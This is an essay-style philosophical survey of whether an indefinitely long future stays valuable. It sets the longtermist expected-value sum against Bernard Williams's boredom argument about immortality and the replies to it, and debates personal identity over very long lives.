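# Does an indefinitely long future stay valuable? Arguments about immortality and the longtermist sum

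## The question and the longtermist sum

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. The case for it rests mostly on how long that future could be. Humankind could last for a very long time, and if each further century of good lives adds as much value as the one before, a future a thousand times as long is a thousand times as good. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) contrast longtermism, which considers thousands or millions of years, with ordinary calls for long-term thinking about poverty or the climate, which concern the coming decades or perhaps the next century.

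Philosophers who write about immortality have often been less optimistic about added time, arguing that a life can go on too long. Bernard Williams, a British moral philosopher, argued in the 1970s that an endless human life would eventually become unbearably tedious. Others doubt that anyone could remain the same person through such a life, or think that things matter to people partly because time is short.

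One claim is about a person and the other about humankind, so both could be true. But if more time can add less and less to one life, or even spoil it, then someone who multiplies value by duration needs a reason to think the same cannot happen to humankind. Whether it can happen depends on what longtermists multiply.

### The argument in steps

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defend the strong version of the view. In the most important decisions that people face today, they argue, any option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the far future, and it brings much larger benefits there than in the near future. The far future begins, for their purposes, about a hundred years from now. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

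1. The future holds, in expectation, a vast number of beings whose lives matter. (To get an expected number, multiply each possible number by its probability and add up the results.)
2. A given amount of well-being counts the same whenever it occurs.
3. The value of a future is the total well-being in it.
4. People can now change the chance that humankind enters a state that then lasts, extinction being the clearest case.
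5. So the best of these actions do far more expected good in the far future than the same money could do in the near future.

Greaves and MacAskill treat step 3 as a simplification. They argue that the case still holds under risk aversion, extra weight for the worse off, and several rival views about population, and they say their list of variations is far from exhaustive. They regard step 2 as nearly indispensable.

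Step 2 rules out what economists call pure time preference, a preference for good things to come sooner just because they are sooner. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, support this step with a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from torture in a hundred years. Surely one should save the two. They add that joy and sadness, unlike pounds, "do not have diminishing marginal utility". The torture case doesn't establish this further claim, because it varies only the date of the suffering and leaves open whether the billionth joy of a certain kind adds as much as the first. Someone could consistently hold that dates never matter but that a joy adds less value when it is repeated.

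Step 4 addresses the worry that the effects of present actions fade out. Greaves and MacAskill accept that this happens in some decisions. But Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a putting green in a high wind, where the ball rolls about until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is one such hole, and survival is another, shallower one.

Even if every step holds, the conclusion may be narrower than it sounds. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out that the standard argument supports spending significantly more to reduce a few technological dangers, and that it applies to philanthropists, some policymakers and people choosing a career. It does not show that the far future should determine everyday decisions.

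### How many lives

Most of the population figures come from Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021). About 100 billion people have lived so far. Newberry estimates how many are still to come by multiplying an expected duration by a number of lives per century. If humankind stays on Earth for another million years, a cautious figure for a mammal species, and the population stays near the 11 billion that the United Nations projects for 2100, then about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) people are still to come. Greaves and MacAskill take six scenarios from Newberry, three of which allow for digital life, meaning conscious beings that run on computers.

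| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, digital life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, digital life | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, digital life | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

From the smallest scenario to the largest, duration grows by a factor of 10⁷ and lives per century by a factor of 10²⁴. The largest totals therefore come mainly from how many beings live at once, rather than from how long humankind lasts.

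The largest scenarios also dominate the expected number. A 50% chance of no future only halves it. But if someone who expects 10 billion people per century for a million years gives a 1% credence to a trillion people per century for 100 million years, the expected number goes up a hundredfold. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10²⁴. They also give a low estimate of 10¹⁸, and a restricted one of 10¹⁴ for readers who give no credence to space settlement or digital minds. Newberry's expected figure is around 10³⁰. Greaves and colleagues reach 10¹⁴ more simply, by assuming a 0.1% chance that humankind survives for a billion years at ten billion people per century.

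On any of these numbers, the present is a tiny part of the total. Greaves and Tarsney, who work with 10¹⁶ expected lives, put the next hundred years at 0.000001% of what an existential catastrophe (extinction, or something irreversible and about as bad) would destroy. Their figure seems to allow for only a hundred million lives in the coming century. With ten billion births the share is 0.0001%, and the argument works just as well.

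The choice of estimate matters when comparing ways to spend money. Greaves and MacAskill's benchmark for near-future benefit is antimalarial bednets, which save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They estimate that $100 spent on finding the remaining large asteroids saves 300,000 lives on the main estimate, 0.3 on the low one and 0.00003 on the restricted one. For pandemic preparedness, the figures are 200 million, 200 and 0.02. Both save more lives than bednets on the main and low estimates but fewer on the restricted one, though pandemic preparedness falls only slightly short. Only work on the risks from artificial superintelligence still beats bednets on the restricted estimate, at 100 lives per $100, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that no hard quantitative evidence guides that figure. An argument that reduced the value of the future enough could therefore change which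 spending should take priority.

### The area under a curve

In its simplest form the longtermist sum is population times average well-being, added over time:

V = N₁w₁ + N₂w₂ + … + N_T w_T

Here N is the number of people alive in a period, w is their average well-being during it, and T is the number of periods before humankind ends.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws the same sum as a curve. Time runs along the horizontal axis, from now until the end of humankind at a time τ. The height of the curve is the value of humankind at each moment, which for a classical utilitarian is all the happiness at that moment minus all the suffering. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve, and this equals the average height times the duration:

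V = v̄ × τ

Ord compares the whole future with the present century by multiplying two ratios, how many times better an average future century is than this one and how many centuries there are. Each might be a billion or more. Ord thinks that duration alone is enough to make the case for longtermism, and that it is the less controversial ratio because people disagree a good deal about how to value a larger population.

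The thousandfold claim holds only if v̄ stays the same. If people in later ages live worse lives, the curve falls and the area under it grows more slowly than the duration. Ord's framework can handle that case, but not one in which the value of one period depends on what happened in another, because Ord assumes that each bit of value has a date and that the bits add up. As Ord notes, this still allows some views that are not linear in population. Each extra person alive at a given time could add less value than the last, though the same could not be true of each extra person who ever lives. So a longtermist can deny that doubling the population doubles the value and still believe that doubling the duration does.

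### Long lives, many generations, large populations

A future can be large because people live very long lives, because many ordinary lives follow one another, or because many people live at once. For example, a billion years of human life could be 100,000 people each living for ten thousand years, a hundred generations of 100,000 people living over ten thousand years, or ten million people living within a single century. If every year is equally good, the sum is the same in all three cases.

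Williams's tedium is a problem for people who live ten thousand years, but the longtermist figures do not depend on anyone living that long, and everyone in the scenarios could die at ninety. Newberry counts lives per century in "human-life-equivalents" and assumes that this unit keeps its moral meaning over cosmological timescales. Whether anything like boredom can arise across a succession of short lives, each new to the person living it, is a separate question from whether it arises in a single long life.

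A long life may be endless, open-ended, or finite but vast. An endless life has no last moment. An open-ended life has no fixed end, but an accident or a decision may stop it. A 2015 essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) similarly distinguishes a person who cannot die, a person who does not age but whom violence or some diseases can still kill, and a person who dies only by choice. According to the essay, most supporters of life extension want a life that can still end, while some of the best-known arguments against immortality concern the person who cannot die. According to another IEET essay, Williams also uses "immortal" to mean a life that cannot end, rather than one that lasts a thousand or a million years.

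Although the future of humankind is open-ended, every duration in the table is finite. The longest is ten trillion years, around the time when stars stop forming. Ord also considers only finite futures and asks what happens as they get longer, because infinite totals raise their own difficulties. An argument that works only against an endless life therefore doesn't apply to the longtermist sum as it stands, and would need a version that also covers long finite periods.

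### Adding people up

The sum relies on linear aggregation, which means adding up well-being so that twice as much is always twice as good. It also relies on separability, the principle that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. Ord needs separability only between times, but the simple sum also assumes it between persons. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2024) illustrates both assumptions with an example. Ten billion people exist, each with a well-being of 1. One option raises all of them to 2. Another leaves them at 1 and creates n new people at 1.5.

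With linear aggregation, raising the well-being of the living adds 10 billion units, and creating n new people adds 1.5n. Creating people is better once n passes about 6.7 billion, and the difference grows with every further person. Average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average well-being, favors raising the well-being of the living however large n is. Doing so brings the average to 2, while creating people at 1.5 leaves it below 1.5.

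If the 100 billion people who have already lived each had a well-being of 1, including them does not change how the two options compare by total well-being, because it adds the same 100 billion units to both. It does change how they compare by average. Raising the well-being of the living then brings the average only to about 1.09, and creating n new people gives a higher average once n exceeds roughly 24 billion. Including people whom neither option affects has reversed the ranking by average, which separability rules out.

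In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) explain why many philosophers find such reversals hard to accept. How well the ancient Egyptians lived seems plainly irrelevant to whether someone should have a baby today. Full separability between persons, together with a few other plausible assumptions, leads to an additive view, on which the value of a population is the sum of each life's contribution. But Tarsney and colleagues do not think the Egyptian example establishes full separability. If a child would be much worse off than others in its own community, the welfare of those others may well bear on the choice to have the child, and nobody would find that absurd in the same way.

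Giving up separability may not be enough to avoid longtermism. Tarsney and Thomas prove that if enough people are unaffected by a choice, average utilitarianism and a range of other non-additive views rank the options as additive views do. The 100 billion dead in the example are unaffected by the choice, so they already bring these rankings closer to the additive ones.

Additive views can also value one long life differently from many shorter ones. Under prioritarianism, a gain to someone counts for less the better that person's whole life already goes. Ten thousand good years will therefore normally add less value in one life than spread over a hundred ordinary lives, even if nobody is ever bored. The total value still rises in proportion to the number of people.

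To account for the risk of extinction, suppose the money only raises the chance that the n people will exist by one in a million, instead of creating them for certain. The expected gain falls to 1.5n divided by a million. If n is 10¹⁴, that is 150 million units, far less than the 10 billion from benefiting people already alive. With the same action and odds but an n of 10¹⁸, the expected gain is 1.5 trillion units, 150 times the gain from benefiting people already alive.

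### Where the sum could fail

Arguments about immortality, and some neighbouring arguments about value, suggest six places where the reasoning might break:

- Well-being falls. People who live long enough may run out of things worth doing, and perhaps a civilisation can too. Then w sinks as T grows. The method of adding survives, with smaller numbers in it.

- The person changes. Memories and character may alter so much over a thousand years that the later stretch is no benefit to the person who hoped for it. It is unclear that this lowers a total in which well-being counts the same whoever has it.

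- Valuing needs an end. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler holds that much of what people care about makes sense only because their time is limited. Without that limit, the trouble would be a shortage of anything familiar to put into the sum.

- Moments do not add up. How good a life is may depend on its shape, for instance on whether it gets better or worse, and a sum over periods leaves shape out.

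- Repeated goods count for less. A near-copy, meaning a life or experience that differs very little in kind from one that already exists, may add little to the world even if it is as good as ever for whoever has it. The value of later lives would then depend on earlier ones, and separability would fail.

- The total has a ceiling. If no outcome can be better than some fixed limit, further centuries must eventually add less and less, however well people live in them.

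## Boredom in an endless life

The longtermist sum would overstate the value of very long lives if people eventually ran out of things worth doing. Bernard Williams's 1973 essay *The Makropulos Case* gives the best-known argument that they would. The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek about a singer named Elina Makropulos, whose father tried out an elixir of life on her. As Williams tells the story, she has been 42 for 300 years. She is bored, cold and indifferent, and singing and silence are the same to her. She refuses another dose, which would have given her 300 more years, and dies.

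Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) note in *Immortality and Boredom* that Williams seems to have made Elina Makropulos five years too old, and that she is really 337 with the body of a woman of 37. The error doesn't affect his argument. He thinks that almost anyone with a human character would eventually become as bored as she is, so he doesn't attribute her boredom to her temperament or circumstances.

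### From the badness of death to tedium

Williams begins by asking why death is bad at all. The followers of Epicurus held that it isn't, since the dead are not around to suffer from it. Williams replies that anyone who wants something has a reason to avoid whatever would stop her getting it, and death stops people getting much of what they want.

Not every desire gives a reason to avoid death. A patient may want painkillers for as long as she lives and still want to die. Williams calls her desire for painkillers conditional, because it assumes that she will be alive. A categorical desire makes no such assumption, so it can give her a reason to go on living. Williams's test case is someone who thinks rationally about suicide and decides against it. The desire that moves her can't be conditional, because she is deciding whether to stay alive. She may want to bring up her child or finish a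 book. Most people have many connected projects of this kind, and life would lose its meaning for them only if they lost all or most of them.

Death is therefore a misfortune for anyone who still has categorical desires. But on the same account, someone who has none left has no reason to continue. Williams argues that an endless life would always reach that point, roughly as follows:

1. An endless life is worth wanting only if the person living it is still me, and only if it holds out some hope for the things I now care about.
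2. Over such a life, my character either stays much the same or changes.
3. If it stays the same, then in time everything that could happen to a person of that character, and make sense to her, has happened.
4. If it changes, it is unclear what the later life offers to my present aims, or whether it is still mine.
5. So an endless life is not worth wanting.

Most of the debate about boredom concerns step 3. Suppose that Elina's character had settled by the age of 42. If her later experiences resemble the earlier ones, she goes through the same kinds of love affair and quarrel again and again. If they vary endlessly, Williams thinks her character can stay fixed only if experience no longer affects it, and Elina is detached in this way.

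Williams also borrows Aristotle's remark that a good thing is no better for being eternal, just as a white thing that lasts for ages is no whiter than one that lasts a day. A longtermist can agree that living longer doesn't make someone happier on any given day, because it still gives her more happy days, which add to the longtermist sum. The boredom argument is a bigger threat to the sum because it implies that the days themselves get worse.

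### Why removing the feeling would not help

Williams thinks a drug that stopped boredom would not solve the problem, because the boredom he has in mind is "almost perceptual in character". The bored person correctly notices how little her surroundings now offer her. People can also get this wrong. Someone may be bored by a good lecture because she misses what is good in it, or not be bored because she hasn't noticed that nothing is there. A drug could keep an immortal woman content at every moment by dulling her awareness of other times and other interests, but her circumstances would be as poor as before. Williams therefore asks for something that would make boredom unthinkable, not just something that would remove it.

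How much this matters for the longtermist sum depends on what well-being is. A classical utilitarian has no reason to count the drugged woman's life as less valuable if she really is happy. Williams's point holds only if a life can go badly for someone who feels fine.

Williams gives two objections to the idea that intellectual enquiry, which is absorbing and never runs out of problems, could keep an endless life from becoming boring. First, he thinks it unreasonable to suppose that enquiry would keep fulfilling someone if it were all she could do. Second, if she lost herself in it completely, he doubts that the person who lives forever would still be her. He directs this second objection against a view he finds in Spinoza, that a person is most free when her mind simply follows the order of ideas. Williams says that someone who wants only that can hope that thinking will continue, but it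 need not be her thinking.

In *Dlaczego nieśmiertelność nie jest taka zła* (2016), the Polish translation of his 1994 essay, Fischer replies that Williams confuses what an experience is about with whose experience it is. A mathematician absorbed in a proof isn't thinking about herself, but the thoughts are still hers, and she can look forward to having more of them. This seems right, and it removes the objection about identity, but not the objection that enquiry might go stale if she did nothing else.

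### Pleasures that can be repeated

Fischer objects that Williams keeps asking for a single activity that would never become boring, when nobody expects a mortal life to consist of one activity. An endless life could mix friendship, family, art, sport, study and sensory pleasures, each of which might well become tedious if pursued without a break.

Some pleasures do leave a person with no wish to repeat them. Fischer imagines someone who climbs Mount Whitney to prove that he can overcome his fear of heights. He may be deeply satisfied at the top and never want to climb it, or any other mountain, again. Winning a race or a prize is often like this too. But other pleasures are repeatable, meaning that a person can find them wholly satisfying and still want them again later, though not necessarily at once. Fischer's examples include sex, fine food and wine, and beautiful music. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin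 quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it. If someone spaces such pleasures out sensibly, they might never stop giving her a reason to go on living.

Water is an awkward example because thirst seems to be a conditional desire. People want water given that they are alive, but few stay alive in order to drink it. Music is a better example, but Gorman argues in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited* that even there pleasure is the wrong thing to look at, because people get bored when things stop being interesting, not when they stop being pleasant. On Gorman's account, taking an interest in something means doing things with its various aspects, such as attending to them, judging them and remembering them. Someone who has seen her favourite film hundreds of times may get bored because she has run out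 of things to do with it, even if she thinks no less of it.

Fischer also objects that Williams holds endless lives to a higher standard than mortal ones. Plenty of mortal lives include long stretches of boredom, or even pain, and are well worth living, so Fischer sees no reason why an endless life must be absorbing throughout. Gorman answers by distinguishing kinds of boredom. It can concern one activity or everything, and it can pass or be insurmountable. A mathematician may tire of numbers after seven hours and return to them the next day. A coin collector may lose interest in coins for good and take up something else. Williams fears boredom that covers everything and never lifts, because the bored person is right that nothing is left for her. That would ruin a mortal life as well, but mortals don't live long enough to reach it, so Williams need not apply a double standard.

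In 1976 the philosopher Hunter Steele made an objection similar to Fischer's. He argued that a reasonably happy man would gladly accept an eternal life in which he was bored no more of the time than he is now. Burley (2008), in *Immortality and boredom*, calls this incoherent, arguing that percentages do not apply to infinite durations. That is too strong, because if someone is bored one day in every ten, forever, the share of her life so far that she has spent bored settles at 10%. But Burley is right that a small share guarantees less than Steele supposes. The bored spells could last one year, then two, then three, and eventually a thousand, with nine times as much good time after each, and the share would still settle at 10%.

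### A library with a finite number of books

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin call the loss of all categorical desires "content-boredom", and they doubt that it is inevitable. Many desires concern things other than one's own experiences. Someone who wants to cure diseases will find new viruses and bacteria appearing while she works on the old ones. Someone who sets out to read every interesting novel will find that people have written many more by the time she finishes her list. They suggest that Williams and his supporters imagine human projects as a library with a large but finite number of books, which anyone with endless time could finish, and they question whether the collection is fixed.

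Shelly Kagan, who sides with Williams, grants that there will always be another mathematical problem or painting. But he thinks that after a million years of mathematics, a person will look at an unsolved problem and ask "so what?" Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin think this treats everything people value as a source of information. They argue that it would be odd for someone who has had many friends to say they have now got all there is to get out of friendship. They concede that there may be a limited number of fundamental truths of science, so that someone might one day learn them all, but applying those truths to disease or poverty would still be interesting, and would matter more.

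Gorman defends the library analogy by limiting the library to projects that can interest a particular person. The world may contain infinitely many projects, but a given person can take a real interest in only some of them. Which ones depends on her character and on what she has already done, since one interest leads to another. If the number of projects that can interest her is finite, and she finishes each in a finite time, she will finish them all in a finite time, however many new projects other people create.

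Gorman thinks it would not be enough for an immortal person to make herself take up something new just to keep boredom away. A passenger who wants to get to London takes an "interest" in finding his seat on the plane, but finding it is not something he lives for. A project she adopted only because she needed one would be alien to her in the same way. This seems plausible for projects chosen coldly from a list, but it is less clear for those that people begin for poor reasons and come to love, as happens with many hobbies.

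The argument that an endless life would become boring is weakest in its claim that only finitely many projects could interest each person. For this to be true, a person's character would have to exclude all but a finite number of projects. Excluding some is not enough, because an infinite list with a few items removed is still infinite. Gorman reads Williams as treating this limit as a fact about human psychology. It may be one, but nobody has lived long enough to provide evidence for it.

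Even if Williams is right that an endless life would become boring, his argument doesn't establish when the boredom would begin. A thousand fifty-year projects, done one at a time, would keep someone busy for 50,000 years. An IEET essay reports Samuel Scheffler's argument that Williams's reasoning applies to very long lives as much as to endless ones. That makes it relevant to the finite lives that longtermists count. But then the number of years matters a great deal, and the only figure available is 342, the age at which the fictional Elina tired of life. According to the essay, nobody knows whether a real person would tire of life at that age. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin think three centuries is far too short for a complete loss of interest in life to be inevitable.

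### Too much time to bother

An immortal person could also care about many things and never get round to any of them, which Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin call "motivation-boredom". Todd May, a philosopher who would have liked to be a novelist, points out that if he were immortal he could be one and then the other, because "there would always be time." But if there is always time, there is never a reason to start today. Martha Nussbaum similarly argues that people raise children and make art so intensely partly because they know their chances to do so are limited.

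Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that this worry does not apply to a person who merely does not age, because she can still die in an accident. Steven Austad, a longevity researcher, estimated in 2010 that people immune to ageing and disease would live for 5,775 years on average before dying in an accident. She therefore can't assume that she will have time for everything. She may feel less hurried than people do now, but people now live much longer than people did 150 years ago and have not lost the will to act.

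Even a person who could not die would have reasons to do some things soon. The pyramids are crumbling. A child walks for the first time only once, and a father who wants to see it has to be there. Someone in agony now gets little comfort from the thought that there is plenty of time. The father's reason would be just as good if he and the child were both going to live forever. These cases show that endless time would not remove every reason to act promptly, though a good deal of what people now do by a certain age might well slide. (Scheffler's claim that people could not value things at all without scarcity goes further than this.)

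### Desires that come back

Jeremy Wisnewski, whose argument Burley sets out in detail, replies that an immortal person who runs out of categorical desires could regain some of them, so even total boredom need not last forever. He imagines wanting to be the best musician ever by mastering every instrument. After a little under a million years of practice he succeeds, and since he has no other projects, he sinks into the boredom that Williams describes. A few hundred years later somebody invents a new instrument, and the desire comes back. His other example is a desire to experience every possible bodily pleasure, which revives when people invent film, video and eventually virtual reality.

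Burley finds neither life desirable. The musician wants to outdo people who have only decades to practise, so he is like Gulliver racing the tiny Lilliputians. They have trained for years and sprint as fast as they can, but Gulliver wins at a brisk walk and has little right to feel pleased about it. On bodily pleasures, Burley says that Wisnewski has switched, without saying so, from new pleasures to new ways of getting pleasure. Technology may supply new ways without end, but if the sensations are familiar, they are just what Williams would expect an immortal person to tire of.

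The Gulliver case works only because Wisnewski made the desire competitive. Burley himself allows that mastering instruments could be satisfying for its own sake, and a musician who wants only that has nothing to be embarrassed about. Gorman's objection applies to this musician too, since new instruments would keep him interested only if they were interestingly different. A guitar with twice as many strings might be different enough, but a trumpet with a slightly longer bell probably would not. So Wisnewski has shown that total boredom could end if the world keeps producing real novelty, but not that it would end.

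### Whether desires can do the work

Some critics think Williams goes wrong earlier, when he explains everything in terms of categorical desires. According to the podcast Mortality Matters, Ben Bradley and Kris McDaniel argue that no kind of desire can play every role Williams's argument requires.

Categorical desires are supposed to persist when a person considers their own death, give them a reason to avoid it, and make up their character. A desire might meet one of these requirements but not another. A mother's desire that her daughter flourish meets the first, since she wants this whether or not she is there to see it. But if the daughter will do just as well without her, the desire gives her no reason to stay alive. An author's desire to finish a book could be categorical, meaning she wants to live in order to finish it, or conditional, meaning she wants to finish it only if she lives.

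This damages Williams's theory more than his conclusion. The same Mortality Matters episode suggests that the argument could work without some of his assumptions. Someone could drop the term "categorical desire", say only that people need something to live for, and still worry that they would run out of it.

In *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality* (2021), Mitchell-Yellin suggests that Elina is bored because she has lost her values, and offers this instead of Williams's explanation. If her categorical desires have disappeared, then by Williams's own standard for being the same person she is no longer there to be bored. If she still has them but they no longer move her, something must explain why she has stopped identifying with them. A further desire can't explain it, since she might fail to identify with that one too.

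On his account, to value something is to be disposed to think it good, to respond emotionally to how it fares, to see reasons for responding this way, and to want to protect or promote it. Someone who wants a watch can't sensibly go on wanting to get it once she has bought it, though she may want to keep it or show it off. But she can sensibly go on valuing it, and she never quite finishes looking after it. If people live for what they value, getting what they want is much less of a threat than Williams supposed.

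The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun objects that things may stay as valuable as ever, but people rarely have an endless capacity to do anything with that value. Mitchell-Yellin answers with the examples of a lifelong Red Sox fan who still agonises over every defeat, and a woman in her eighties, married since she was eighteen, who holds her husband's hand as he dies. He adds that people can value something without showing it. A father busy getting his children to bed may not care about a new scratch on his watch, but then dig frantically through the recycling when he realises he is about to lose it.

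But the marriage lasted less than seventy years, and the father's indifference lasted one evening. If he had ignored the watch for ten thousand years, it would be hard to claim that he still valued it. A person can also have a reason to go on living without finding life interesting, just as a night watchman may care very much about the paintings he guards and still be very bored. Mitchell-Yellin's account explains better than Williams's why an immortal person might still have something to live for, but it is less helpful for judging whether she would enjoy her life.

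On Mitchell-Yellin's argument, the danger also comes from changes in the world rather than in the person. People can want things that do not exist yet, but Mitchell-Yellin argues that it makes no sense to go on valuing a thing once it has gone. An immortal woman who loves a mortal man will lose that relationship, and over enough time she will also lose landscapes, works of art and careers. She will end up with nothing to live for unless she comes to value new things as fast as the old ones vanish, and that is partly a matter of luck.

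### What someone could know before drinking the elixir

Gorman makes the strongest case they can for Williams from his premises, then rejects his conclusion.

Some categorical desires might never run out. A painter may want to paint the best picture she has ever painted. When she succeeds, she can want the same thing again, and she will face a new problem with each attempt. Someone else may want to do one good deed a day, and will keep finding people who need different kinds of help.

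The painter's case is weaker than it looks because a brain of fixed size can tell apart only a finite number of pictures. In an endless life, her pictures must therefore eventually stop getting better. That point could be so far off that no finite life would come near it, but Williams was writing about endless lives, which would reach it.

Forgetting may help relieve boredom. After a thousand years away from the piano, someone could learn it again with fresh excitement. Gorman thinks this would work only for some people. An astute immortal would realise that she had probably done all this before and grown tired of it. Some people would find that thought crushing, while others would not mind and would start learning again.

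Gorman concludes that some people could enjoy an endless life, but that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. Many people are confident that they would enjoy it. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit reportedly said that he never tired of *The Marriage of Figaro* or *Tristan and Isolde*. But decades of enjoying them are poor evidence about what he would enjoy after ten thousand years.

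Gorman treats the choice of whether to drink the elixir as a bet, and assigns a mortal life a value of 100. Someone who drinks it gets an infinitely good life if her interests last and an infinitely bad one if they don't. If both outcomes have some chance of happening, the expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, so Gorman advises great caution.

The infinite loss arises only if the immortal person can't choose to die. Elina chose to die, so her loss was finite. Suppose that each good year is worth 1 and each bored year −1, and that a woman enjoys a thousand years, gets bored, and takes ten years to decide to die. Her life is worth 990, compared with 100 for the mortal life. She would have to be bored for 900 years before her life was worth no more than the mortal one.

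In *Should we want to die?*, an April 2026 essay for the University of Colorado Boulder, Fileva argued that it is better to have the choice to live longer than not to have it. Unless anti-ageing treatment became compulsory, nobody would have to live longer than they wished. She suspects that Williams's view is an adaptive preference, a tendency to think better of what one can get than of what one can't. If humans had evolved to live for thousands of years, as bristlecone pines do, nobody would think it greedy to want to live that long.

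This may explain why Williams's conclusion appeals to people, but it can't show that the conclusion is false, since people sometimes believe true things for bad reasons. Fileva also takes seriously the idea that human psychology may not suit very long lives, and that some people couldn't bring themselves to stop, like someone who can't leave a cult or a very bad job. She sees these as reasons for caution, but not for giving up on longer lives.

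Williams has not shown that boredom is inevitable. He would have to rule out every human character in every kind of world, and his case for a finite stock of interests rests on a psychological claim that he illustrates with a character from a play. His critics draw their examples from lives of less than a century, so they have not shown that boredom is unlikely either. Some people would probably become bored, particularly those with narrow interests or in a world that had stopped changing. This risk is a weak reason to expect the added years to be bad on balance if a person lives for several centuries and can end her life when she chooses. But even a small chance of permanent boredom is a serious reason to refuse a life that she could never end.

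## Remaining the same person over a very long time

An immortal woman might escape boredom if her character changed every century or so, because she could keep finding new things to live for. But Williams requires that the person who survives is still her (the identity condition), and that the life ahead suits the aims she has now (the aims condition). He doubts that a life with so much change could meet both.

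A longer life can satisfy one of the two conditions without satisfying the other. Suppose a doctor offers a novelist 300 more years but warns her that the treatment will turn her into a contented accountant with no interest in books. She may well still be the same person, since she will have the same body and remember her earlier life. But if she wants to live in order to write, the doctor is offering her nothing she wants.

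### Serial lives and Teiresias

Williams applies these conditions to two kinds of very long life. In one, a person lives through a series of disconnected lives. At the end of each, she loses her memories and starts again with a new character. She never gets bored, because everything is new to her. Whether she meets the identity condition depends on what makes someone the same person over time. If it is memory, she dies at each break, but if a continuing body is enough, she survives. Williams can leave this open, because he thinks that serial lives fail the aims condition anyway. The novelist can't look forward to finishing her book in the next life, because she won't remember starting it.

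His other model is Teiresias, the seer of Greek myth who lived both as a man and as a woman. Williams imagines someone who lives a series of varied lives and remembers them all, so forgetting is no longer the problem. He objects that this being would have no character. As Greene (2017) explains in *Value in Very Long Lives*, Williams thinks that a person's character comes partly from having had some experiences and not others, and that it leads her to seek out some and not others. Teiresias ends up having done and wanted everything. Williams concludes that he is a phenomenon rather than a person, and it is hard to see what aims he could carry from one life to the next.

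The amnesiac and Teiresias are extreme cases. Most people of sixty have dropped many of the aims they had at twenty but kept a few.

The aims condition also seems too strict. A six-year-old who wants to drive trains and finds kissing disgusting would see little to like in the life of a happily married solicitor, but it would be a mistake for her to refuse to grow up. Williams could reply that a six-year-old has hardly any settled aims to lose, while the novelist has many. That explains why the novelist would lose more by changing, but it doesn't show that she has no reason at all to want the later life.

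### Keeping some projects and changing others

Thompson (2018), in "Intimations of immortality", argues that Williams overlooks possibilities on both sides of his dilemma. People could have been less disposed to boredom than they are, so boredom is not inevitable for every possible immortal. And an immortal person could keep some of her most important desires and projects while cycling through others. For example, a woman might love the same husband and play the cello forever, but work as a vet for one century and a builder for the next. The marriage and the cello would keep her recognisably herself, and the changes of career would give her variety.

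This works only if the projects she keeps also keep interesting her. If she eventually tires of the cello, she has to either give up part of what made her herself or put up with being bored by it. Still, Thompson needs only a few lasting projects, and these are much easier to believe in than a whole character that never exhausts its interests. The repeatable pleasures Fischer describes are plausible candidates.

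*Bergson, Heidegger, and the Temporality of Immortality* (Oskam and Buben, 2026) discusses a looser arrangement proposed by the philosopher Chappell, who compares a life to an indefinitely long rope whose strands are projects. No strand has to run the whole length, because each overlaps with others. The cellist could give up music after 400 years if by then she had taken up other projects she cared about, and she could later give those up in the same way.

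The rope gives her less than Thompson does, because although she has something to live for at every moment, none of her present projects is left far enough along the rope. Oskam and Buben ask why it should matter if an immortal person's values change over long periods, given that the norms that guide people's lives already shift between periods and cultures. The change may matter to her now, if she is deciding whether she wants to live that long, even though it need not matter to her once it has happened.

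### Forgetting slowly

Greene tries to show how immortals could avoid boredom without changing character. Williams compares immortals to the Bourbons, the French royal family who supposedly learned nothing and forgot nothing. But there is no reason to think that people who lived longer would have better memories, and remembering the whole of an endless life would probably require an infinitely large brain.

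Experiences seem repetitive only to someone who remembers having had them. In Greene's example, you may have sat at the same restaurant table and eaten the same meal before, but if you have no memory of it, the evening can be as exciting as a first visit. Greene therefore recommends a memory much like the one people have now, fairly accurate about the recent past and fading slowly after that. The variety in a person's life must last longer than her memory. If she remembers about 200 years and has 300 years' worth of different things to do, she can repeat the same 300 years forever without noticing.

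Williams might reply that getting bored by repetition is part of a person's character, so anyone who stopped getting bored would no longer be the same person. Greene finds this implausible. Drugs for anxiety and depression act on the brain, and we don't usually think that a patient who recovers has become a different person. Some people also seem happy with routine, such as a walk at dawn, a few hours in the garden, and dinner with wine at sunset.

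Slow forgetting is a clear improvement on serial lives. The woman never loses everything at once, so she can form an intention in one decade and carry it out in the next. But slow forgetting only partly meets the aims condition. If she wants music and friendship in her life, she can expect to have both in a thousand years, because her character will be the same. But she can't look forward to watching her daughter flourish then, because she will no longer remember her. Greene accepts that people living such lives would know they would one day forget everyone they now care about.

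The psychologist Shimon Edelman considers this kind of loss more serious. In *Identity, Immortality, Happiness* (2018), he argues that nobody can combine a life many times longer than normal, an identity built from accumulated memories, and occasional joy in discovering something new. Discoveries have to be stored in memory, which is finite, so over a long enough life new memories will push out old ones, and parts of the self will be lost with them. Adding more memory would not help, because an ever-growing store of experience would change the person beyond recognition.

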